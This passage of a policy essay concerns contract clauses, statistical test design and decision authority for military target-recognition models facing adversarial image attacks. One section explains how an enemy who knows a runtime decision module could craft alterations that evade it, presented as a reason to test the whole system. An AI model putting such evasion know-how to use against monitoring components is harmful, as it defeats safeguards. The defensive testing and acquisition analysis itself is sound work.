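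Testers should withhold the test images from the supplier. If they cannot run the model themselves, MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggests sending the supplier unlabelled images and scoring the answers it returns. This works for clean accuracy but not for robust accuracy against PGD, because testers have to calculate each alteration from the model itself. The contract therefore has to give them the model's weights or equivalent access. Suppliers may regard the weights as trade secrets, and the Department of Defense suggests that buyers could invite bids with different levels of access to see how access affects the price.

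Overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a test set contains 970 lorries, of which the model gets 940 right, and 30 launchers, of which it gets 15 right. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, but its average accuracy across the two classes is 73.5%. The clause should set limits for missed targets, targets of the wrong type and civilian vehicles taken for targets, and testers should report each type of error with and without an attack.

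The supplier should also deliver a standard model of the same design, trained on the same images with equal care. Testing both models on the same set shows the buyer how much lower the robust model's clean accuracy is. This gap is better used to inform the buyer than as a pass-or-fail limit. A supplier could meet such a limit by training the standard model badly, and *VanillaBench* shows how much the gap depends on the standard model used for comparison. The Department of Defense also advises that comparative requirements, such as detecting targets as well as a person does, are hard to test.

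### How many test images

A test on a sample of images gives only an estimate of a model's accuracy. MIT Lincoln Laboratory advises making the test set large enough to keep random variation small. If the true accuracy is about $p$ and the buyer wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus $m$, the usual formula for the number of images is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For a margin of 3 points ($m = 0.03$), this gives about 384 images for a clean accuracy of 90% and about 1,060 for a robust accuracy of 55%. Robust accuracy needs more images because results vary most when a model is right about half the time. Testers can digitally alter the images they use for clean accuracy, so 1,060 images are enough for both tests, and the margin for clean accuracy shrinks to 1.8 points. If they have to mount reflectors on real vehicles, they need about 1,060 physical trials, which few programmes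 could afford.

The formula assumes that the images are independent. Ten successive video frames of one lorry contain much less information than images of ten different lorries. If the results within each group of ten frames have a correlation of 0.5, testers need $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ times as many images, or about 2,110 frames from 211 groups instead of 384 independent images.

Accuracy on rare classes is even harder to measure. If a model recognises 27 out of 30 launchers, its true accuracy on launchers could plausibly be between 74% and 97%. To show with 95% confidence that the model mistakes fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles for targets, testers need to run it on 299 civilian vehicles without it making that mistake once.

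The clause must also assign the risk that a model passes or fails by chance. Suppose the buyer requires 88% clean accuracy and accepts any model that scores at least that on 384 test images. A model with a true accuracy of 86% has about a one-in-eight chance of passing. If the supplier may try five times with fresh images, the chance of passing at least once rises to about one in two, so the clause should limit repeat tests.

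A stricter buyer could require the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 88%. The test would then need about 1,770 images to give a model with a true accuracy of 90% a four-in-five chance of passing. With only 384 images, the model would usually fail even though its true accuracy is above 88%.

Testing the robust and standard models on the same images gives a more precise estimate of the accuracy gap between them. Suppose only the standard model is right on 8% of images and only the robust model is right on 2%. The gap is 6 points, and testing both models on the same 384 images estimates it to within about 3.1 points. With a separate set of 384 images for each model, the margin would be about 3.6 points. A margin of 1 point takes about 3,700 shared images.

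A fuller sample clause for the three candidates might read:

> The government will select at least 1,800 test images and withhold them from the supplier. The classifier shall correctly label at least 88% of these images when they are unaltered. It shall correctly label at least 50% when government testers with full access to the model use AutoAttack to change each pixel of the processed image by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for each result must reach the minimum. Testing must also show, with 95% confidence, that the classifier mistakes fewer than 1% of unaltered civilian vehicles for targets. The supplier shall deliver a standard model with the same design and training images as the classifier, to be tested on the withheld images.

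The clause should apply again after every update. The Department of Defense warns that retraining a model on new data always changes its performance, usually by an unpredictable amount.

### Switching between models in use

A requirement with different values for each threat level may need two models in one system. The Department of Defense describes such a design, called runtime assurance, in which a machine-learning model that performs well on average runs alongside a less capable but more dependable alternative. For each input, a decision module chooses which output to use. It might check whether the input lies outside the range of the training data, or whether a tiny change to the input would change the answer.

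For target recognition, the standard model could handle ordinary images and the robust model could take over when the module suspects an attack. If the module's suspicions are unrelated to which images each model gets right, the accuracy of the invented pair would be:

| Attacks detected | False alarms on unaltered images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 95.7% | 32.5% |
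| 90% | 5% | 95.7% | 50.5% |
| 90% | 20% | 94.8% | 50.5% |
| 99% | 50% | 93.0% | 54.6% |

If the module detects 90% of attacks, the pair meets minimums of 94% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, while neither model meets both alone. The module should switch readily, because sending an unaltered image to the robust model lowers accuracy by only 6 points, while missing an attack lowers it by 45.

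These figures assume that the enemy does not try to fool the decision module. An enemy who knows how the module works can look for an alteration that fools the standard model and that the module fails to detect. If this lowers the detection rate from 90% to 45%, robust accuracy falls to about 30%. The clause must therefore require testers to attack the whole system, including the decision module.

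The department wants testers to verify that the module recognises in real time when the main model is unreliable, that switching in both directions is fast and reliable, and that the alternative performs well enough on the inputs it receives. They also have to check for harmful interactions between the parts and confirm that the system stays within its power and cooling limits. Size need not be an obstacle for small networks, since two of the radar models that Wickramasinghe and colleagues compressed take up less than 1 MB each.

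False alarms are a much bigger problem if the system falls back on a human operator. A system that examines 2,000 vehicles an hour with a false-alarm rate of 5% would send the operator an unnecessary image every 36 seconds. The department says human monitoring has to remain effective under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom, so a short demonstration with fresh operators would be weak evidence that it does.

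A commander could instead switch every drone to the robust model at once when the threat level rises. This avoids a decision on each image, but it needs timely evidence that attacks have begun. Zhang and colleagues found that printed patches worked only at low altitude, so the rule for that threat could depend on the drone's altitude. The robust model is the safer default against enemies who can attack without warning. It is the better choice, by the break-even calculation, for any image with more than about a 12% chance of alteration.

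Operators need to know which model is running, because the same displayed confidence may correspond to a different accuracy in each model. An operator used to the standard model may trust the robust one too much on clean images. The force also has to test and retrain both models.

### What public military documents ask for

A limited search of public documents up to October 2026 found no military requirement, and no solicitation for a system to be fielded, that sets values for both clean and robust accuracy. This is weak evidence about practice, because armed forces often keep performance requirements secret. Some public documents cover related questions.

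*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) presents a 14-item checklist for the detailed requirements that programme offices derive for AI components. Pomales and Charnetzki work for MITRE, a research organisation that supports the Pentagon's developmental-test office. The items include monitoring the model's performance, defining what happens outside its safe operating range and replacing the model for retraining. No item requires a value for clean or robust accuracy. Under cybersecurity, the paper suggests protections such as firewalls and access controls, which would not stop an enemy from painting a truck to mislead the model.

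In a solicitation reproduced by Everglade as *HR001125S0009 SABER*, DARPA asked for a team and a toolkit to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and helicopters in operational tests. Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, told prospective bidders in a briefing that the security risks of such systems in operations were unknown and that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings. A programme office choosing an attack and a budget for a contract in 2025 would have had little field evidence to guide it.

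The US Army has asked companies about both target recognition and assurance. SamSearch's *AI BASED ATR (ABA) TECHNOLOGIES FOR RADAR* (2025) lists an Army request for information on AI that recognises targets in SAR images, to inform later purchases. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Army was also looking for reliable ways to certify AI performance.

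Requests for information are a good place to start, because the buyer has not yet committed to any thresholds. The Department of Defense encourages testers to help shape these early notices. The Army could ask each company to report clean and robust accuracy for several versions of its model and for a matched standard model, and compare the answers before setting its minimums.

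## Who sets the balance in acquisition

Every model that a contractor delivers has some balance between clean and robust accuracy, whether or not the requirement mentions both. In the United States, an armed service states the need, other officials may validate it, and an acquisition executive and a programme manager trade performance against cost and time. A contractor's engineers train the model, testers measure it, and a senior official approves its use. Each knows only part of what is needed to choose the balance. If no official specifies a value for robust accuracy, the engineers choose the balance through their training settings.

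### The service that states the need

A requirement usually starts with staff in an armed service, who describe a task that their forces cannot do well enough, such as finding missile launchers from a drone. They can set minimums for both clean and robust accuracy. They can ask intelligence officers how often the enemy is likely to tamper with what the sensor sees, and ask commanders how bad it is to miss a launcher compared with striking a bus by mistake. The staff rarely know which combinations of clean and robust accuracy are attainable, because nobody has trained a model for the task yet. They are accountable for whether the system meets a real military need, which may not become clear for years.

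The combatant commands, which run operations in a region such as the Pacific, normally depend on the services for equipment. Since January 2026 they have also been able to specify requirements themselves. According to the slides *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a command can specify tasks, conditions and standards without a service sponsor if leaving a capability gap open would be an unacceptable risk. This format suits a requirement for both clean and robust accuracy. The task could be to identify launchers, the conditions could include vehicles with reflectors or striped paint, and the standard could be a minimum share of launchers identified in each condition.

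However, requirements may become less specific. The Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, plans to write requirements for whole portfolios of systems. Its November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* would base them on operational outcomes instead of technical requirements for each system. That fits the guidebook's advice not to prescribe AI. But if the outcome is "find 90% of launchers" and the requirement doesn't say that the enemy will try to hide them, a supplier can meet it with a standard model.

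### The end of joint validation

Under JCIDS, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers chaired by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, validated many of the services' requirements. JCIDS made survivability, including against cyberattack, a standard key performance parameter. This gave reviewers an occasion to ask how a model would perform under attack, but it did not require them to ask for a robust accuracy figure.

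Bertuca (2026) writes in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* that the plan to scrap JCIDS became public in August 2025. In its memorandum of 7 November 2025, the Department of Defense ordered the Joint Staff to begin dismantling the system immediately and to rescind its manuals within 120 days, or by early March 2026. The department also told the council to stop validating individual services' requirements as far as the law allowed. The replacement, the Joint Force Requirements Process, took effect on 15 January 2026.

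Each service now validates its own requirements. The council ranks operational problems that the services share. According to the slides, when it reviews a service's requirement, it checks for interoperability, relevance to those problems, and duplication. A model that fails under attack could pass all three checks. The services are now responsible for the certifications that JCIDS required. The council can still call in a programme, but only after someone has noticed a problem.

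The practical loss for robust accuracy is probably small, since no known requirement from the JCIDS years set both clean and robust accuracy. The change has more effect on who could introduce such a requirement. Under the old system, a single council could have told all the services to state a robust accuracy. Now each service has to decide for itself, and they may adopt different attacks and attack budgets for similar sensors.

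### The acquisition executive and the programme manager

A programme manager runs one programme, while a portfolio acquisition executive (PAE) is accountable for a group of related ones. Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025), a law firm's summary of the reform, lists cost, schedule and performance decisions among the PAE's responsibilities, with speed as the priority. Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, adds that PAEs report directly to their service's top acquisition official and can move funding and waive standards that are not required by law or for safety.

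Lawyers disagree about the new structure. Holland & Knight says PAEs replace the existing programme executive officers, while Steptoe's *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process* places them above those officers. The strategy supports the first reading, since the department intends to realign the existing officers as PAEs and perhaps merge some of their offices.

PAEs can influence robust accuracy without discussing it, because they control the money for extra computing and the time for retraining, and they can accept a model that falls short of a requirement. The exception for safety may protect only some robustness standards. A limit on how often an attack makes the model mistake a bus for a target could count as a safety standard, but a limit on missed launchers probably would not.

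A PAE can get good technical advice. The U.S. Department of War wants PAEs to have direct authority over specialists in contracting, testing and systems engineering. These specialists could plot the combinations of clean and robust accuracy that are attainable for a given sensor, if the PAE asks them to.

The incentives favour results that appear early. The planned portfolio scorecards cover delivery of capability, growth in production, use of commercial products and unspecified "other key performance metrics". The department also wants to reward programme managers who take risks that succeed. Leaving out adversarial training is such a risk, and it appears to succeed for as long as nobody attacks the model. Longer terms may help, because a manager is more likely to still be in the job when an attack comes. The law firm Wiley reports minimum terms of four years, with two-year extensions, in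 *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*.

### What reaches a Capability Trade Council

Under the U.S. Department of War's plan, Capability Trade Councils are to replace Configuration Steering Boards, which review changes to requirements in major programmes. PAEs and programme managers can trade requirements by themselves "within specified thresholds". If a trade exceeds a threshold, or they think it needs wider discussion, the PAE can take it to a council that includes the operational community.

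This works only for measures that have a threshold. Suppose a requirement sets minimums of 88% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, and a supplier that is running late offers a model that is ready now, with 92% clean accuracy and 35% robust accuracy. Accepting it would breach the robust threshold, so the programme manager has a clear reason to consult the people who will use the system. If the requirement sets only the clean threshold, the same model exceeds it by 4 points, so there is no trade-off on paper for the council to discuss.

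A breach might not guarantee a discussion either, because under the strategy the PAE "can" involve the wider community but does not have to. Covington reads the councils' powers broadly, as covering both trade-offs between requirements and waivers of technical standards that no statute requires. On that reading, a council could waive a robust accuracy requirement as well as defend it, but operational staff would at least be present.

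### How the contractor's settings decide by default

If a contract requires 88% clean accuracy and does not mention attacks, the contractor's engineers still have to choose between ordinary and adversarial training. If they choose adversarial training, they also have to set the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps. If they use TRADES, they also choose β, the weight on stability under attack.

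These settings imply a view of the enemy. Applying the break-even formula to the four small CIFAR-10 networks from the TRADES experiments, and counting all mistakes equally, shows when each would be the best of the four:

| β | Best if the enemy alters |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | less than about 20% of images |
| 1 | about 20% to 40% |
| 3 | about 40% to 70% |
| 5 | more than about 70% |

The percentages would be different for a military sensor. But an engineer can build in an assumption about the enemy without considering the enemy at all. Copying β = 5 from a benchmark experiment amounts to assuming that the enemy alters most of what the sensor sees, and skipping adversarial training amounts to assuming that the enemy seldom interferes.

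The engineers know best which accuracies are attainable, because they have trained the candidate models. But they may never see intelligence on the enemy's methods, and they have no authority to decide how many missed launchers are as bad as one strike on a bus. They answer to their employer for meeting the contract at a profit. If the contract measures only clean accuracy, a contractor that responds to those incentives will leave out adversarial training, because it multiplies the computing cost and lowers the only figure the customer checks.

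Competition strengthens the effect. The U.S. Department of War wants to replace long studies of alternatives with experiments and demonstrations of existing products and prototypes. In a demonstration without an attack, a contractor that had prepared for attacks would look worse than a rival that had not.

A programme office can question the training settings at a design review, but this will settle the balance only if an official thinks to ask about it. A classified requirement may already state both accuracies. A contractor may also add robustness unasked to protect its reputation, but it still chooses how much to add. The argument rests on what the documents require and on the contractor's incentives, not on a documented case in which an engineer's setting decided how a fielded model behaved.

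### What testers can do about it

Testers cannot choose the balance, but they may be the first people in government to see what it is. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as intended against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those whose software points out possible targets to an operator.

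A tester can therefore justify attacking the model even if the requirement does not mention attacks. But the directive does not set a pass mark, so if a tester reports robust accuracy of 10% as a serious weakness, the contractor can reply that it has met every number in the contract. The directive also does not cover software that only helps analysts search drone video and is not part of a weapon.

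The department's Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, sets out procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing checks whether typical users can do their job with the system in realistic conditions. The manual comes from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which reports to the secretary and Congress and is independent of the people who buy the weapons. By law, a major programme must complete initial operational testing before it moves beyond low-rate production.

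In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office cut from 94 people to 46. The directive and the manual stayed in place, but the cut halved the staff who could check that programmes follow them. In its strategy, the U.S. Department of War gives oversight of testing back to the services for most programmes, and says its changes return the office to the oversight role that the law intended. A recognition model that arrives as a software update to an existing drone is a likely candidate for service oversight.

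A service's own testers may know the sensor and the mission better than a central office does, but they are also closer to the people who want the system delivered. The strategy would give PAEs supervisory authority over testing specialists, and technical experts would be expected to help reduce the testing that weapons need for certification and acceptance. An attack test that isn't in the requirements would be easy to drop. But the department also wants to invest in simulation and automated testing. Attacks on recorded images run entirely on a computer, so they would fit into that plan at little cost.

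### Approval to field

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Unless the weapon qualifies for an exemption, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. Software that highlights a target and leaves the decision to fire to an operator does not need this review, so the service's own acquisition officials approve it.

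Whoever signs the approval is most directly accountable for what happens next, but has few options by then. They can reject the model, delay it or restrict its use, for example by keeping the drone at altitudes where printed patches are hard to resolve. They cannot change the balance between the two accuracies without sending the model back for retraining and retesting. If the test report gives only clean accuracy, they have no reason to send it back.

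The review before formal development is a better opportunity, because the contractor can still design for accuracy under attack. The three officials could refuse to approve an autonomous weapon until its requirement includes a figure for it.

### Powers in force and powers announced

Some of the reform documents changed who decides at once, while others describe plans:

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
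| Services validate their own requirements | In force under the process that began on 15 January 2026 |
| Services give acquisition staff more freedom to trade performance | Ordered as part of reviews, with detailed plans due by about August 2026 |
| PAEs take over major acquisition activities | Two-year transition, to about the end of 2027 |
| Capability Trade Councils replace the steering boards | Announced in November 2025, with a directive on their decisions to follow |
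| Services oversee the testing of most programmes | Under way since 2025 |

The reviews come from the Department of Defense's November memorandum, which lists faster delivery, lower cost, and use of recent technology as the purposes of the extra freedom. Resistance to attack is not among them, though a service could use the same freedom to accept lower clean accuracy in exchange for higher robust accuracy.

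Congress passed its own acquisition reforms in the fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025 and includes provisions on PAEs and the joint council. The arrangements for the trade councils are less settled. The U.S. Department of War planned to revise its statute-based guidance on steering boards and to extend the councils' coverage to all major programmes. It left smaller programmes to additional guidelines. A recognition model bought as a small software project might therefore never be reviewed by a council, even once the councils are working.

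### Who accepts the risk in the United Kingdom

The UK Ministry of Defence treats this as a question of who accepts the risk. Its main directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), requires each of the ministry's main organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how the organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI. One of those principles is reliability, which includes robustness and security. The most serious ethical risks go to the ministry's top officials or to ministers.

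A risk decision is harder to bypass when a named officer has to make it than when it is an unstated assumption in a contractor's code. If a project team reports that its model gets only 10% of images right under attack, that officer has to accept or refuse the risk. In the US documents, the corresponding official mainly trades performance against cost and schedule, and outside the senior review of autonomous weapons it is harder to see who accepts AI risk.

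The British arrangement still depends on the project team measuring robust accuracy and recognising a low figure as an ethical risk. Mistaking civilian vehicles for targets is clearly an ethical risk, but missing launchers when the model is under attack looks more like an ordinary performance shortfall, and the decision could stay with the project team. JSP 936 is a general policy, so it also leaves each project to decide what accuracy is good enough.

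### Should programmes make this decision?

The case for letting the programme set the balance is strongest where the enemy adapts quickly. If Russian crews can repaint their trucks every few weeks, a requirement that takes a year to revise will be out of date. A PAE who controls the money, the engineers and the testing can order a new balance along with the next update. Programme staff also know what is technically possible, while a committee outside the programme might demand a combination of clean and robust accuracy that no model can reach.

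Hegseth made the general argument in a speech on 7 November 2025, which Steptoe quotes. He said the Pentagon must "increase acquisition risk to decrease operational risk", and would buy an "85% solution" and improve it over time. Waiting for a perfectly robust model would leave a force without any recognition software, which is also a risk.

Whether gradual improvement works depends on what the first version lacks. A model with 90% clean and 55% robust accuracy is a reasonable starting point, and later versions might raise both. If the first version has 96% clean and 10% robust accuracy, making it robust will probably mean giving up clean accuracy that its users have come to rely on. They would see the update as a step backwards, and the programme manager would have to defend it without a past attack to cite.

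The argument against delegating the balance to a programme office is that the office is badly placed to judge how likely and how harmful attacks are. The break-even rate depends heavily on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and intelligence staff and commanders have to supply those estimates and the expected attack rate. The programme office is responsible for delivery, and in their November memorandum, Department of Defense leaders told every organisation to judge itself by whether it was speeding up delivery. The office can report clean accuracy as soon as it has labelled images, but robust accuracy takes longer to measure and makes the product look worse.

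Dividing the decision would keep most of the speed. The service or combatant command would name the attacks it expects and set minimums for clean and robust accuracy after seeing what early versions can achieve. Above those minimums, the PAE and the contractor could choose the perturbation budget, β and everything else about training, and change them with each update. The operational users would have to agree to go below either minimum, through a Capability Trade Council or, for small programmes, a simple written approval. Operational staff would have to say how often they expect the enemy to interfere, but they would not need to understand adversarial training.
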